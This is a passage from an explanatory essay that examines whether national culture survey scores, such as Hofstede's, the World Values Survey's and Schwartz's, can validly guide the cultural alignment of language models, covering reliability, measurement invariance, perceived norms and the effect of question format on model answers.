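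Luther and Brown also cite a minimum of ten populations and point out that they have 56. But the manual sets a practical minimum of ten countries for checking whether a dimension's questions go together, and their study covers only six. Their results suggest that the questions don't work as scales for models. On 10 of the 24 questions, the average answers of all 56 combinations lay within about one point of each other, and the researchers attribute most of the differences in each dimension to one or two questions. The questions work little better as scales for human respondents. Gerlach and Eriksson found an alpha of −0.71 for power distance, which means that answers to its questions tended to be negatively correlated even across countries.

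The comparison with published scores is the most serious problem. Hofstede and Minkov state that new scores are not comparable with published ones, because comparisons require samples of similar people. A language model has no age, job or schooling to match with those of Hofstede's IBM employees. In 2013, Hofstede criticized two researchers for a similar comparison. They had given an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies and were surprised that the scores differed from IBM's. Hofstede replied that surprise would have been justified only if the scores had been similar. He added that new studies usually reproduce the differences between countries.

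Each dimension's formula also includes a constant that the researcher chooses. Changing it moves every score in a study by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons within the study, but it does affect every distance from a published score. Suppose a model scores 60 on a dimension where one country has 40 and another has 80. Lowering the constant by 10 puts the model closer to the first country, and raising it by 10 puts it closer to the second. Luther and Brown set the constants so that the middle of the range across their results was 50. Adding or removing one extreme model could therefore change how "American" all the others appear. Luther and Brown call an alignment strong if the average distance is below 15 points per dimension, so a moderate shift can change whether an alignment counts as strong.

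A companion study by the same researchers, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, has the same problems and one more. To get the models to answer, it changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". The models' answers therefore describe a perceived norm, as those of GLOBE's managers did, while the published scores come from people who answered for themselves.

In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) avoid the problem of the constants by comparing a model only with itself. They tested JEV, a TypeSafe model that gives a probability for each answer option and never writes text. JEV answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas with matching descriptions of age and gender. They subtracted the American scores from the Saudi ones, which canceled out the constants, and compared the result with the difference between the two countries' published scores. Their units of evidence were the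 matched personas, not the repeated answers, which were almost identical (ICC = 0.997).

In English, switching from American to Saudi personas moved the scores 87% of the way along the published difference. The six differences together still missed the published ones by 62% of their size, where a model showing no national difference would miss by 100%. The largest error was in long-term orientation, Hofstede's dimension for putting future rewards ahead of tradition and present obligations. Saudi Arabia is 10 points above the United States in Hofstede's scores, but 33 points below it in JEV's. JEV's Saudi personas were prouder of their country and cared more about doing a friend a service. Both answers sound plausible for a Saudi persona, but the formula counts them as short-term orientation, and together they reversed the difference.

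Asseri and Asseri's results also show that national scores become less informative as personas get more specific. In English, personas that specified only a country reproduced 96% of the published difference between Saudi Arabia and the United States. Adding both gender and age reduced this to 85%, and in Arabic the share fell from 81% to 57%. Older Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than young ones, a difference about as large as the gap between the two nationalities. The researchers treat the published difference as a rough benchmark and don't claim to know how well JEV matches Saudis or Americans today. Their design can show how a model portrays two countries relative to each other, which is about all that VSM 2013 can support.

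### Do group labels help predict individual judgments?

Developers face the same problem when they use annotators' backgrounds to predict their judgments. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using data from 5,002 Americans who had rated online comments as toxic or not. Their basic model learned from each annotator's own ratings. A second added a component shared by everyone in the same group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components but assigned people to groups at random.

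The version with real groups didn't significantly beat the other two for any group, as it should have if group membership carried useful extra information. For women, for example, the F1 scores were 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. The researchers don't conclude that backgrounds are useless. Their model had already learned from an average of about 17 ratings per person, and a group label may add little once a person's own choices are known, but a chatbot has no such record for a new user.

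In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. Including age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions of how annotators in the training data would rate new texts. An arbitrary ID number for each annotator helped much more, and adding the background information to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, background information gave practically no improvement over the text alone.

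The background information helped partly because it identified individual annotators. The improvement came mainly from annotators with an unusual combination of traits. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn her personal habits from that description. Its predictions will then seem to reflect how such women judge texts, although it has learned about only one of them. Similarly, a dataset with few annotators per country could make individual habits look like cultural patterns.

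Neither study tested country, which may be more informative than age or gender. Country did help Wightman and colleagues make predictions about people new to their analysis. But they were predicting each person's average agreement with a model over many questions, which is easier than predicting one person's judgment of one text.

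## If most variation is within countries, are national averages still real?

A country's average can be real, and precisely measured, even if it reveals little about any one citizen. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend national culture on this basis against researchers who doubt that nations are useful units because people within them differ so much. They argue that culture belongs to groups by definition, that averaging removes the noise in individual answers, and that nations pull their members toward a common center. Two of the four authors are also defending their own research, since Welzel helped create the Inglehart–Welzel map and Michael Minkov collaborated with Hofstede.

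### Culture as a property of societies

Akaliyski and colleagues say that studying differences among individuals contradicts the concept of culture. A definition can't settle whether country scores are useful, but the idea behind it is reasonable, because a country can have features that its people disagree about. Sweden's school system, for example, would still be a feature of Sweden even if half of Swedes wanted to change it.

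Schwartz calls a society's culture a "latent hypothetical construct", in a passage quoted in Smith and Bond's *Cultures and Persons* (2019). Researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to infer it from signs such as practices, symbols, norms and the values common among its people. Personal values are therefore only one sign of a culture, and people can live in a culture without sharing all of its common values.

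Smith and Bond explain that researchers once thought country scores represented an outlook that a nation's people shared, but country accounted for only 6% to 26% of the variance in Schwartz's own value types. Smith and Bond therefore treat a score as an indicator of an underlying structure, shaped by history, that may include family relations, schools, workplaces, laws and language. The Japanese user may not want to defer to her parents but still have to deal with relatives, teachers and employers who expect her to.

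A low ICC doesn't count against culture in this sense. That makes the account hard to refute, so it needs some other test. Smith and Bond consider the strongest argument for country scores to be that the scores predict other facts about countries, taken from independent sources. They cite a meta-analysis with 87 significant country-level effects for individualism–collectivism and a mean effect size of 0.46. If the mean covers only significant effects, it is probably too high. They also say that the scores don't predict how individuals behave.

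Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, want to completely separate cross-cultural psychology from what they call comparative culturology. Cross-cultural psychology compares minds, and usually looks for traits that exist in people whether or not anyone measures them. Comparative culturology compares societies, using dimensions that researchers construct. A dimension combines variables that are related in meaning and correlate across countries, but it doesn't need a single hidden cause. The Human Development Index similarly combines income, schooling and life expectancy into a useful score for a country, and nobody expects each citizen to have a "development" trait.

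This answers one common criticism of Hofstede, that the questions behind a dimension don't correlate among individuals. But their country averages still have to correlate, and in Gerlach and Eriksson's data from 57 countries, those for the four individualism questions in his current questionnaire didn't. So the defense of national averages doesn't validate every questionnaire used to produce them.

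Other measures of individualism do better. The supplementary materials for *Individualism–Collectivism* compare five of them across 37 countries. Four, based on Minkov's work, the World Values Survey, GLOBE and Schwartz's values, correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.92. Hofstede's original scores correlate with them at 0.70 to 0.79. Measures that use different questions and respondents would be unlikely to agree this well if country averages were just sampling noise.

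Two sets of national scores can agree strongly overall and still leave room for large errors about particular countries. Hofstede's and Minkov's scores correlate at 0.74, yet Hofstede's put the United States far above Japan on individualism, while Minkov's newer scores put Japan slightly ahead. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues are among the leading defenders of national averages, but they reject Hofstede's, the best-known set. They reexamined the validity of his scores in *Individualism–collectivism*, and the University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* reports that the research found major flaws in his 1980 rankings.

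### What averaging removes

Akaliyski and colleagues call their second point the "miracle of aggregation". One person's answer to a survey question depends partly on mood, misreading and chance. When many people's answers are averaged, these influences mostly cancel out, leaving the tendency those people share.

The reliability of a country average is the share of variation in the measured averages that reflects real differences between countries and not the luck of who was sampled. With n respondents per country, it is:

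reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With 1,200 respondents, a typical size for a national survey, and an ICC of 0.10, this gives 120 / 120.9, or about 0.99. Country accounts for only a tenth of the variation among people, but the country averages have almost no sampling error.

| Respondents per country | Reliability if the ICC is 0.02 | Reliability if the ICC is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
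| 50 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 1,200 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Country averages are less reliable when samples are small. At an ICC of 0.02, the median for Hofstede's IBM questions, about half of the variation between country averages would be due to chance with 50 respondents per country, the number he and Minkov recommend. In an alignment dataset with 20 annotators per country, chance would account for an even larger share.

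Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a translation makes a question about obedience sound harsher in one language, it affects everyone who reads it, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted average. The same happens if people in a country tend to choose extreme answers. Minkov tried to limit this problem in a survey of 56 countries by offering only three answer options. According to Smith and Bond, his new collectivism scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.89 with earlier measures. However, high reliability alone is no evidence that a question means the same thing everywhere.

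Random error also makes the ICC of single questions too low, which helps the case for national averages. Suppose a question has an ICC of 0.10, so 90% of the variance is within countries. If half of that is random error, real differences among compatriots account for only 45% of the original variance, and the corrected ICC is 10 / (10 + 45), or 0.18. For two countries one between-country standard deviation above and below the mean, the chance that a random person from the higher country really scores above a random person from the lower one then rises from 68% to 75%.

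The correction matters, but even after it, 82% of the real variation in this example is within countries. For the ICC to reach 0.50, eight-ninths of the variance within countries would have to be error, and much of that variance is genuine disagreement. If a Japanese woman values obedience far more than her compatriots do, averaging removes that real difference just as it removes measurement error.

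When Akaliyski and colleagues averaged people's answers to the World Values Survey by town and region, nations accounted for most of the variation. A hypothetical example shows how much this result depends on averaging. Suppose 10% of the variance in a value lies between countries, 5% between towns in the same country and 85% between people in the same town. Averaging 50 people per town shrinks the contribution of differences between people from 85 points to 1.7, which raises the countries' share of the total from 10% to 60% even though people's answers are the same.

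The result implies that towns and regions within a nation are fairly similar on average. If 30% of the variance lay between towns and 60% between people in the same town, the same averaging would raise country's share only to 24%. This similarity is evidence for national culture, but the result doesn't show how similar the people within a town are.

This result probably differs from the 16% to 21% of the variation that Taras and colleagues found between countries because, although they also used group averages, their groups were of a different kind. A town's average blends nurses, students, managers and pensioners, whereas the average of a sample of nurses preserves whatever is distinctive about nurses.

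The two teams do disagree about the importance of groupings other than country. Akaliyski and colleagues report that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and various social and demographic categories, explain almost no variance beyond what nations explain, whereas Taras and colleagues consider occupation and wealth better guides than country. Wightman and colleagues' European results fall between these two positions.

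### Do nations pull people toward a center?

In the boldest part of their defense, Akaliyski and colleagues compare a nation to a gravitational field that draws people into orbit around its central tendency. They accept that other forces also act on people, but argue that subcultures stay within a limited distance of the national culture. In their data, individuals' values form concentric circles around the national center. When they plotted various groups from within five large countries, the groups formed distinct national clusters.

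The clusters are good evidence that groups in one country resemble each other. The circles are weaker evidence that a country pulls people's values toward its average, because almost any roughly bell-shaped data is densest near its average. People who had never influenced each other would form the same pattern if their values varied this way. Evidence of a pull would have to show values changing, for instance immigrants' values shifting toward those of their new country the longer they stay.

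A country's average may also describe few of its people. On a map with two unrelated axes and a bell-shaped spread on each, only about 12% of a country's people are within half a standard deviation of its center. With an ICC of 0.10, if one country is one between-country standard deviation above the mean on some value and another is one below, 37% of the people in each are closer to the other country's average than to their own. National averages can still have a reliability of 0.99 under these conditions.

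### How answers can reveal a country

If countries overlap so much on each question, it may seem impossible to tell where someone is from by their answers. In fact it can be fairly easy, provided there are enough questions. Suppose two countries differ by d = 0.3 on every question, which is a small difference, and that a person's answers are unrelated to one another apart from the effect of country. The differences then add up, and with k questions the combined difference is:

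D = d × √k

With 40 questions, D is 0.3 × 6.3, or 1.9, and the best guess about which of the two countries a person comes from is right about 83% of the time. With 100 questions, D is 3 and the guess is right about 93% of the time.

Real answers are usually correlated, because someone who values obedience may also value tradition, and the second answer then adds less new information. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.1 within each country between every pair of answers that point to the same country. Even this weak correlation keeps the accuracy below 69%, no matter how many questions there are. (Some other patterns of correlation would do less harm.)

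| Number of questions | Accuracy if answers are unrelated | Accuracy if answers correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 68% | 63% |
| 40 | 83% | 67% |
| 100 | 93% | 68% |

*Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) examined 40 values and found that two underlying components explained 80.7% of their variation across nations. This supports the defenders, since it means that countries differ in a few broad, recognizable ways rather than in 40 unrelated ones. But this is a pattern among countries, while the accuracy in the table depends on correlations among people within each country, which can be quite different.

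Predicting a person's answers from her country remains inaccurate. In the same example, knowing her country lets someone guess whether one of her answers is above or below the midpoint between the two averages with only 56% accuracy. A guess about her country can combine weak evidence from all 40 answers, but a guess about any one answer has only her country to go on. High accuracy in recognizing countries, such as the 89.4% that a classifier in the alignment project PLURAL reached with five countries, is therefore compatible with heavy overlap between countries on every question. It doesn't show that a model can predict what a user thinks from where she is from.

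### Countries with a common past

The argument that country scores predict other facts about countries has a statistical weakness. Researchers usually treat each country as a separate piece of evidence, but countries borrow from their neighbors and inherit customs from common ancestors. Tonga and Tuvalu, for example, are more than 1,500 kilometers apart but have similar languages and customs because Polynesians settled both. If the same settlers brought both a custom and a value to ten countries, finding the two together in all ten may amount to a single observation.

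Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how much nations resemble each other because of proximity and shared ancestry. They used the distance between capitals to measure proximity and a family tree of the world's languages to measure shared ancestry. Ancestry accounted for roughly half of the variation between nations on the traditional–secular axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and roughly 80% on the survival–self-expression axis. They also found strong evidence that ancestry influences individualism.

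They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection. An ordinary analysis should find a false relationship about 5% of the time. It did so up to 77% of the time when both variables were very similar among neighbors, and up to 36% when both closely followed ancestry. Controlling for continent, a common remedy, still left a false positive rate of 35% when neighbors were similar. Models that accounted for the distances between all pairs of countries did better but still produced false positives in 23% of cases.

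Among 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8% contained even one analysis that tried to correct for the problem. When Claessens and colleagues reanalyzed 12 published correlations with corrections, six were compatible with no relationship, including two of the six from research on values. They caution that they tested only the simplest version of each analysis, so they can't reject the original claims outright.

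In *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025), Akaliyski objects to making such corrections routine, arguing that they can remove bias, improve precision, do nothing, reduce precision or introduce bias, depending on what causes what. For instance, if wealth shapes values and rich countries tend to be neighbors, controlling for location removes much of the variation that would reveal the effect. In a reply to an earlier commentary by Akaliyski, Claessens and colleagues say they think he overstates the concerns. Both sides agree that countries aren't independent, and the advice to begin with a causal model seems sensible whichever correction follows.

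The dispute concerns relationships between country-level variables. *How culturally unique are pandemic effects?* points out that the problem is most evident when researchers use one such variable, like disease, to predict another, like individualism. It doesn't undermine a plain comparison of averages. If large, comparable samples show that Swedes accept homosexuality far more than Nigerians do, the gap is real even if the countries' ancestry helps explain it. But the problem does weaken the evidence that country scores measure something deeper, because some of the correlations behind the mean effect of 0.46 may reflect common history. The size of the ancestry effect also suggests that part of what people call national culture is shared across larger families of countries.

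### Borders that don't match cultures

National culture should be hardest to find in Africa, where colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for the people living there. Taras and colleagues note that Nigeria dates from 1914, when Britain merged two neighboring colonies for administrative convenience. In 2012, Minkov and Hofstede tested whether nations matter by grouping regions with similar values, ignoring which country each region was in. If nations matter, regions of the same country should end up together. In seven African countries, 58 of 64 regions did.

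In *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, Van Pinxteren (2019) saw a flaw in using administrative regions. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the same average however much the groups differ. He repeated the analysis with ethnic and language groups, using the Afrobarometer, a large African opinion survey. Of the 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 67% clustered with others from their own country.

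National culture still holds up under this harder test, but much less well, and the result depends heavily on the country. All nine groups from Botswana fell into one cluster, and so did all twelve from Liberia. Uganda's 14 groups were scattered over nine clusters, and Zambia's four groups each fell into a different one. Van Pinxteren concludes that national culture data are usable for some African countries and not for others.

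His questions are mostly about politics, and some are about the president's performance or the state of the economy. People in the same country could answer these more alike because they are judging the same government, or less alike if the president favors one group. The percentages are therefore rough, but they still give far less support to a dataset with a single "Ugandan" profile than to one with a single "Botswanan" profile.

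Regions can also be cultural units. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* analyzed 18,768 respondents from 60 Russian regions and found a dimension of individualism–collectivism similar to the one that separates nations. So even where national averages are meaningful, a developer who chooses them over regional ones needs a better reason than that the data are sorted by country.

### Which uses of averages the defense supports

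The defense works best for claims about whole populations. Researchers can use national averages to compare societies, track how they change, and, if they account for shared history, study how values relate to laws or schooling. Developers can use them to decide where to recruit annotators, because annotators from countries that differ on a question are likely to give judgments that a single-country sample would miss. Developers can also ask a model to simulate a thousand people from a country and check whether the average answer matches the national average.

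Such a check should include the spread of answers, which is as much a property of a country as its average. Smith and Bond describe an index that uses the variation in people's answers to World Values Survey questions to measure how strict social norms are in 68 nations. A model that gave every simulated Korean the Korean average would match that average exactly but miss the variation among Koreans.

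Little in the defense of national averages supports giving one persona a country's average opinions, rewriting answers that contradict the average, or grading advice to a single user by her country's score. An average can still be a weak first guess about a person's views, and a better one on questions such as homosexuality, where some countries differ greatly.

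## Do survey answers show what people want in concrete situations?

Even the soundest uses of national averages assume that a survey question measures the same thing in every country and that the answers reveal something about what people would choose in practice. But someone can tell a pollster that respect for parents matters a great deal and still take a job abroad that their parents oppose.

### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

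Psychologists speak of measurement invariance when a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group they compare. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested this for the 21 short portraits in the European Social Survey. The portrait of a person who values new ideas and creativity, for example, is meant to measure self-direction. The standard model splits a respondent's answer into three parts:

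answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much she cares about self-direction, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how strongly her answer depends on that value. The intercept is the level from which answers start, and it may be higher in one country if, for example, the word for "creative" sounds more ordinary there. Invariance has three grades, and each adds a condition to the one before.

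| Grade | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | Whether the values have the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How values relate to other things, such as attitudes to immigration |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Country scores are averages, so comparing them requires the strictest grade of measurement invariance. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in two countries, but the intercept is 1.0 in country A and 1.4 in country B. Two women with a self-direction of 4 will on average answer 4.2 in A and 4.6 in B. If the standard deviation is 1, the countries will differ by a d of 0.4 even if their people have identical values. The difference in individualism that Oyserman and colleagues found between Americans and Japanese was only 0.25.

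The test checks whether some questions are out of line with others, so it can miss a distortion that shifts all the answers together, as the reference-group effect might.

Davidov and colleagues used answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries. The portraits could separate only five to eight values within each country, so they merged some neighboring values, such as conformity and tradition, and continued with seven. With a few adjustments, the questionnaire passed the configural and metric tests, but it failed the scalar test, where a common measure of fit fell from 0.91 to 0.82, below the customary minimum of 0.90. They conclude that researchers can study how values relate to other things across all 20 countries, but shouldn't compare the countries' averages on all seven values.

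Some pairs of countries are still comparable. Davidov and colleagues compared Denmark and Spain by letting the intercepts of five portraits differ and relying on the others. Spaniards put more weight on security (by 0.91 points on the six-point scale), and Danes put slightly more on self-direction (by 0.11 points).

A later study, *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* by Davidov, Algesheimer and colleagues, used a looser test that allows small differences between countries. It covered 274,447 respondents from 15 countries. Two broad groups of values, openness to change and self-enhancement, passed in almost every round of the survey, but self-transcendence and conservation passed only for some of the countries. Conservation covers conformity, tradition and security, which developers are most likely to label "collectivist", so the averages are hardest to compare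 on those values.

The World Values Survey, which supplies far more alignment data, does worse. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map exist as consistent orientations in people's answers. The orientations they tested seemed comparable only among a few rich democracies. But Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that their test covered just four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by only one country each.

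Sokolov tested Welzel's newer index of "emancipative values" in all ten zones. The index combines twelve questions in four groups: personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality, and people's say in public affairs. It failed even the configural test. In every zone, at least one question had a weak, insignificant or reversed connection to its group. Only the questions about whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, which make up the choice group, were comparable across countries, and only by a looser test.

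The autonomy group, which failed, includes the questions about obedient and independent children. The gap between Japanese and Americans on obedience is less certain than it looks, because the word may not mean quite the same thing in both countries. Countries differ enormously in their opinions on homosexuality, and those opinions are among the easiest to compare.

### Is the problem overstated?

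Welzel has defended his measures several times. He and Inglehart argue in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its links to other facts, such as how democratic a country is, rather than by whether individuals' answers to its questions correlate. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply on a critic's blog, Welzel complains that the usual tests lead scholars to throw out measures with strong links to such facts.

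Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue mathematically in *Non-Invariance?* that because answer scales have a top and a bottom, an answer given by nearly everyone in a country has little variation left to correlate with other answers. On the questions about children, 3% of people in Japan chose obedience and 60% chose independence. Even if nobody chose both, the correlation between the two answers could not be stronger than −0.22. In the United States, where the shares were 21% and 56%, it could reach −0.58. A test that requires equally strong correlations in both countries may therefore fail even if everyone understands the questions in the same way.

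This is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people misunderstand each other, but it probably doesn't explain all the failures. Sokolov used a method designed for answers in a few fixed categories, which should reduce the problem, and the index still failed the test. He also argues that the index's strong links to democracy are partly misleading, because it mixes several values that may relate to democracy in different ways.

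The two sides also disagree about what the index is. The tests assume that a value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel's team treats the index as a sum of separate components, like the Human Development Index. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for this view. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel's team maintains that it has proved mathematically that failed tests can be an artifact of the scales.

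Wightman and colleagues list this dispute as one of several that alignment researchers inherit when they use value surveys. Even if Welzel is right, his defense covers only comparisons of societies, not personas or labels for individual users.

### Do people follow their questionnaires?

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared people's general values with their judgments of particular cases. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its tables list 924 participants, although the abstract gives "700+". Everyone completed the 21 portraits and Hofstede's current questionnaire. They then gave 6,402 responses to questions about concrete situations.

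For each situation, participants chose a topic and picked a question from a prepared pool. They selected the values that mattered for their judgment from a list of up to about a dozen, or added their own, and ranked them. Then they wrote the answer they would recommend and listed responses they considered inappropriate. They did all this twice, once for their own view and once for what they believed their community expected.

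Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to match the chosen values to Schwartz's ten basic values. When a participant ranked one value above another in a situation, they checked whether her questionnaire put the two in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. Questionnaires from people with very different values matched her rankings less often, so a person's own answers contained some information about her decisions, but very little.

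The test was hard, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Participants chose fewer than three values per situation on average, and the scoring distinguished only the top choice from the rest. The 53% therefore measures how well a questionnaire predicts which of a few relevant values comes first. A questionnaire might be better at predicting which values a person considers relevant at all. GPT-5.4 may also have misclassified some values, and two or three portraits per value give only a rough profile. Still, the result matters because people ask for advice when relevant values conflict.

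The importance of a value also changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20% of the weight on average across the four countries, and self-direction received 15%. In questions about personal life choices, self-direction received 36% and conformity 12%. If the Japanese user's dilemma counts as a life choice, participants from four supposedly collectivist countries would on average give self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity. They might weigh it differently if they saw it as a family matter. Part of the change comes from the topics themselves, because a question about choosing a career brings up freedom of choice. But a dataset that gives a country a single level of "conformity" can't represent the change.

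Participants in different countries also chose slightly different situations. Singaporeans picked religion about 2 percentage points more often than the average of the four countries, and Chinese participants picked family about 1 point more often. The selection of questions probably exaggerates cultural contrasts in general. GPT-5.2 helped filter the pool to keep questions on which models playing members of different cultures gave different answers, and participants could then use only questions they rated as culturally distinctive.

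### Groups within a country

On Schwartz's values, the average gap was 0.306 points between groups within a culture, defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity, and 0.354 points between cultures. This assumes that Yao and colleagues list the two figures in the same order as the two comparisons. At first sight, a developer's choice of which Koreans to recruit matters almost as much as the choice between Koreans and Japanese.

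The comparison probably understates how much country matters relative to demographic group, because small groups differ more by chance. If the standard deviation is 0.8, two groups of 20 people with the same true average will typically differ by about 0.2 points, and two groups of 200 by about 0.06. Some of the demographic groups must have been small, since Japan and South Korea had only 186 participants each. The study also covers only Asian countries, and a comparison with, say, Sweden or Nigeria might well have produced larger gaps between cultures. The study supports recruiting a broad mix of people in each country, as Yao and colleagues recommend, but it can't show how much country matters compared with age or region.

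### Why people prefer one answer to another

If questionnaires reveal so little about decisions, developers might hope to learn people's values from preference pairs instead. Yao and colleagues studied how often values drive preferences in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated models' answers. They used only conversations meant to be about values or controversial subjects, and had GPT-5.4 classify the reasons people gave for their preferences.

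In 775 conversations, only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values or cultural perspective. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual quality in 29.5% and fluent writing in 17.4% (people could give several reasons). People didn't mention values much more often when the two answers expressed very different values. The share was 5.7% in the quarter of cases where the answers' values were most alike, 15.5% in the next quarter and 10.4% where they differed most.

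People don't always know or state their reasons, and someone may call an answer "helpful" because it fits her values. So the true share could be well above 11.4%. But a developer who treats every Korean preference as evidence of Korean values will also teach the model which answers were better written or more accurate.

Even an answer in someone's own words can leave their values unclear. Re3Culture asked whether neighbors should pressure residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Two Singaporeans gave almost the same answer, that it should be a personal choice, but they prioritized different values. One put educating people with facts first, then using resources responsibly, while the other put people's freedom to choose first. Their answers alone don't show that they might disagree about a public information campaign.

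Asking people to rank their values helps, though less than Yao and colleagues suggest. A language model rated 95.3% of the written answers as consistent with the values selected by the people who wrote them, and still rated 84.5% as consistent when the researchers swapped the top two values. Most answers therefore fitted either order, so the ranking adds information that a reader could not get from the answer.

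### What people value and what they think others value

Re3Culture also separates personal values from perceived norms. One Singaporean participant considered whether a person should keep in the background and avoid the spotlight. When answering for her community, she ranked modesty first and advised people to be humble about their successes. Her own first choice was rewarding competence, and she wrote that nobody should ever be forced to stay in the background. A dataset that recorded only her answer for the community would suggest that Singaporeans value modesty more than she does.

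Participants' personal values were similar overall, but not identical, to the values they thought their community held. In nearly all the cultures tested, models playing members of that culture gave answers closer to the perceived community values than to the personal ones. This makes sense if models learn about a culture mainly from texts that describe it, since such texts tend to repeat its best-known norms.

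People can be badly wrong about what others in their country are like. Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked nearly 4,000 people in 49 cultures to describe the typical member of their culture, then compared the answers with measurements of personality. People from the same culture tended to agree, but their descriptions didn't match the average personality measured there. So if annotators agree about what "people here" are like, that is only weak evidence that they are right. Errors in the personality measurements may explain part of the mismatch, however, because in the research on conscientiousness, perceptions of national character matched people's behavior better than their ratings of themselves did.

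In a 2020 study of Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by asking about a specific opinion. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did too. When the researchers told some of them the true level of support, these men became more willing to help their wives look for work. If an alignment project had asked such men what Saudis think, it would have collected a norm that most of them privately rejected.

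The same experiment shows why developers can't simply ignore perceived norms. The men's mistaken belief had influenced what they did, and their behavior changed once it was corrected. In 2010, Chiu and colleagues argued more generally that people's shared perceptions of what is common in their culture shape behavior separately from their own values. If the Japanese user thinks everyone around her expects obedience, that belief may affect her decision even if neither she nor most of her friends care much about obedience.

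In *What kinds of value motives guide people in their moral attitudes?*, Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015) asked 1,456 students in eight countries, including Japan, Brazil, Turkey and Germany, how important various values were to them personally and how far their society expected people to hold them. The researchers then used both sets of ratings to predict the students' attitudes to moral questions about lifestyle and sexuality.

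Students who personally valued conservation more than openness to change tended to judge more strictly, but those who only thought their society expected conservation did not. Yet attitudes were stricter in countries where students, on average, perceived a stronger expectation of conservation. The average perception in a country thus seems to matter more than any one student's perception. With only eight countries, other differences between them could explain the pattern, and students' perceptions may partly reflect how strict the people around them really are.

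Annotation instructions should therefore state whether annotators are to report social norms or personal preferences. A model that helps someone anticipate how her relatives will react needs data on norms. If it uses the same data to predict what she wants for herself, it will treat social pressure as her own preference.

### Closed questions and open answers

Most tests of cultural alignment give a model a survey question and a fixed set of answers. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) examined how much the results depend on this format. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. Each model answered ten questions from the World Values Survey and the 24 in Hofstede's questionnaire in four formats: with the usual options, with the options reversed, in free text with an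 instruction to take a clear stance, and in free text without that instruction. GPT-4o then matched the free-text answers to the survey's options.

The format changed the results a great deal. When GPT-4o answered as a German and rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, it chose 6. With the scale reversed, it chose 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, Llama 3.3's match with German survey answers, when tested in German, rose from 51% with fixed options to 87% in unrestricted text. DeepSeek-R1's score in English fell from 89% to 75% with the same change.

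Kabir and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that models are better aligned with cultures when they can answer freely. The usual closed format gave the best exact match in about 20% of cases with prompts in the local language and 33% with prompts in English. If all four formats worked equally well, each would come first about 25% of the time. The test also used only ten survey questions, so a single answer changes the exact-match score by 10 percentage points. For all five models, the Bangladesh scores with Bengali prompts are mostly the English-prompt scores shifted by one format, which is probably a copying mistake.

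The open and closed questions also differed in content, not just format. In the closed version of a question from Hofstede's questionnaire, the German persona rates how important pleasant colleagues are. In the open version, he comments on the claim that they are of utmost importance "for the Germans", which is about a perceived norm rather than his own values. The World Values Survey scale for abortion became the claim that abortion is "always justifiable", which many people who accept most abortions would reject.

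There is much stronger evidence that question format changes a model's answers than that open-ended answers are better. Reversing a scale can move a model's "German" view of God from 6 to 3, so a single multiple-choice score is poor evidence of how the model will advise a German user when there are no options to choose from.

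## What do models do when told a user's country or background?

A caricature can exaggerate what is typical of a group, or it can leave out how much the group's members differ. A chatbot that gives every Japanese user the same advice to put duty first leaves out the differences. If that advice also stresses duty far more than most Japanese people would want, it exaggerates too. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers with survey data on both how much they vary within a group and how much they differ between groups.

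### A thousand people and their profiles

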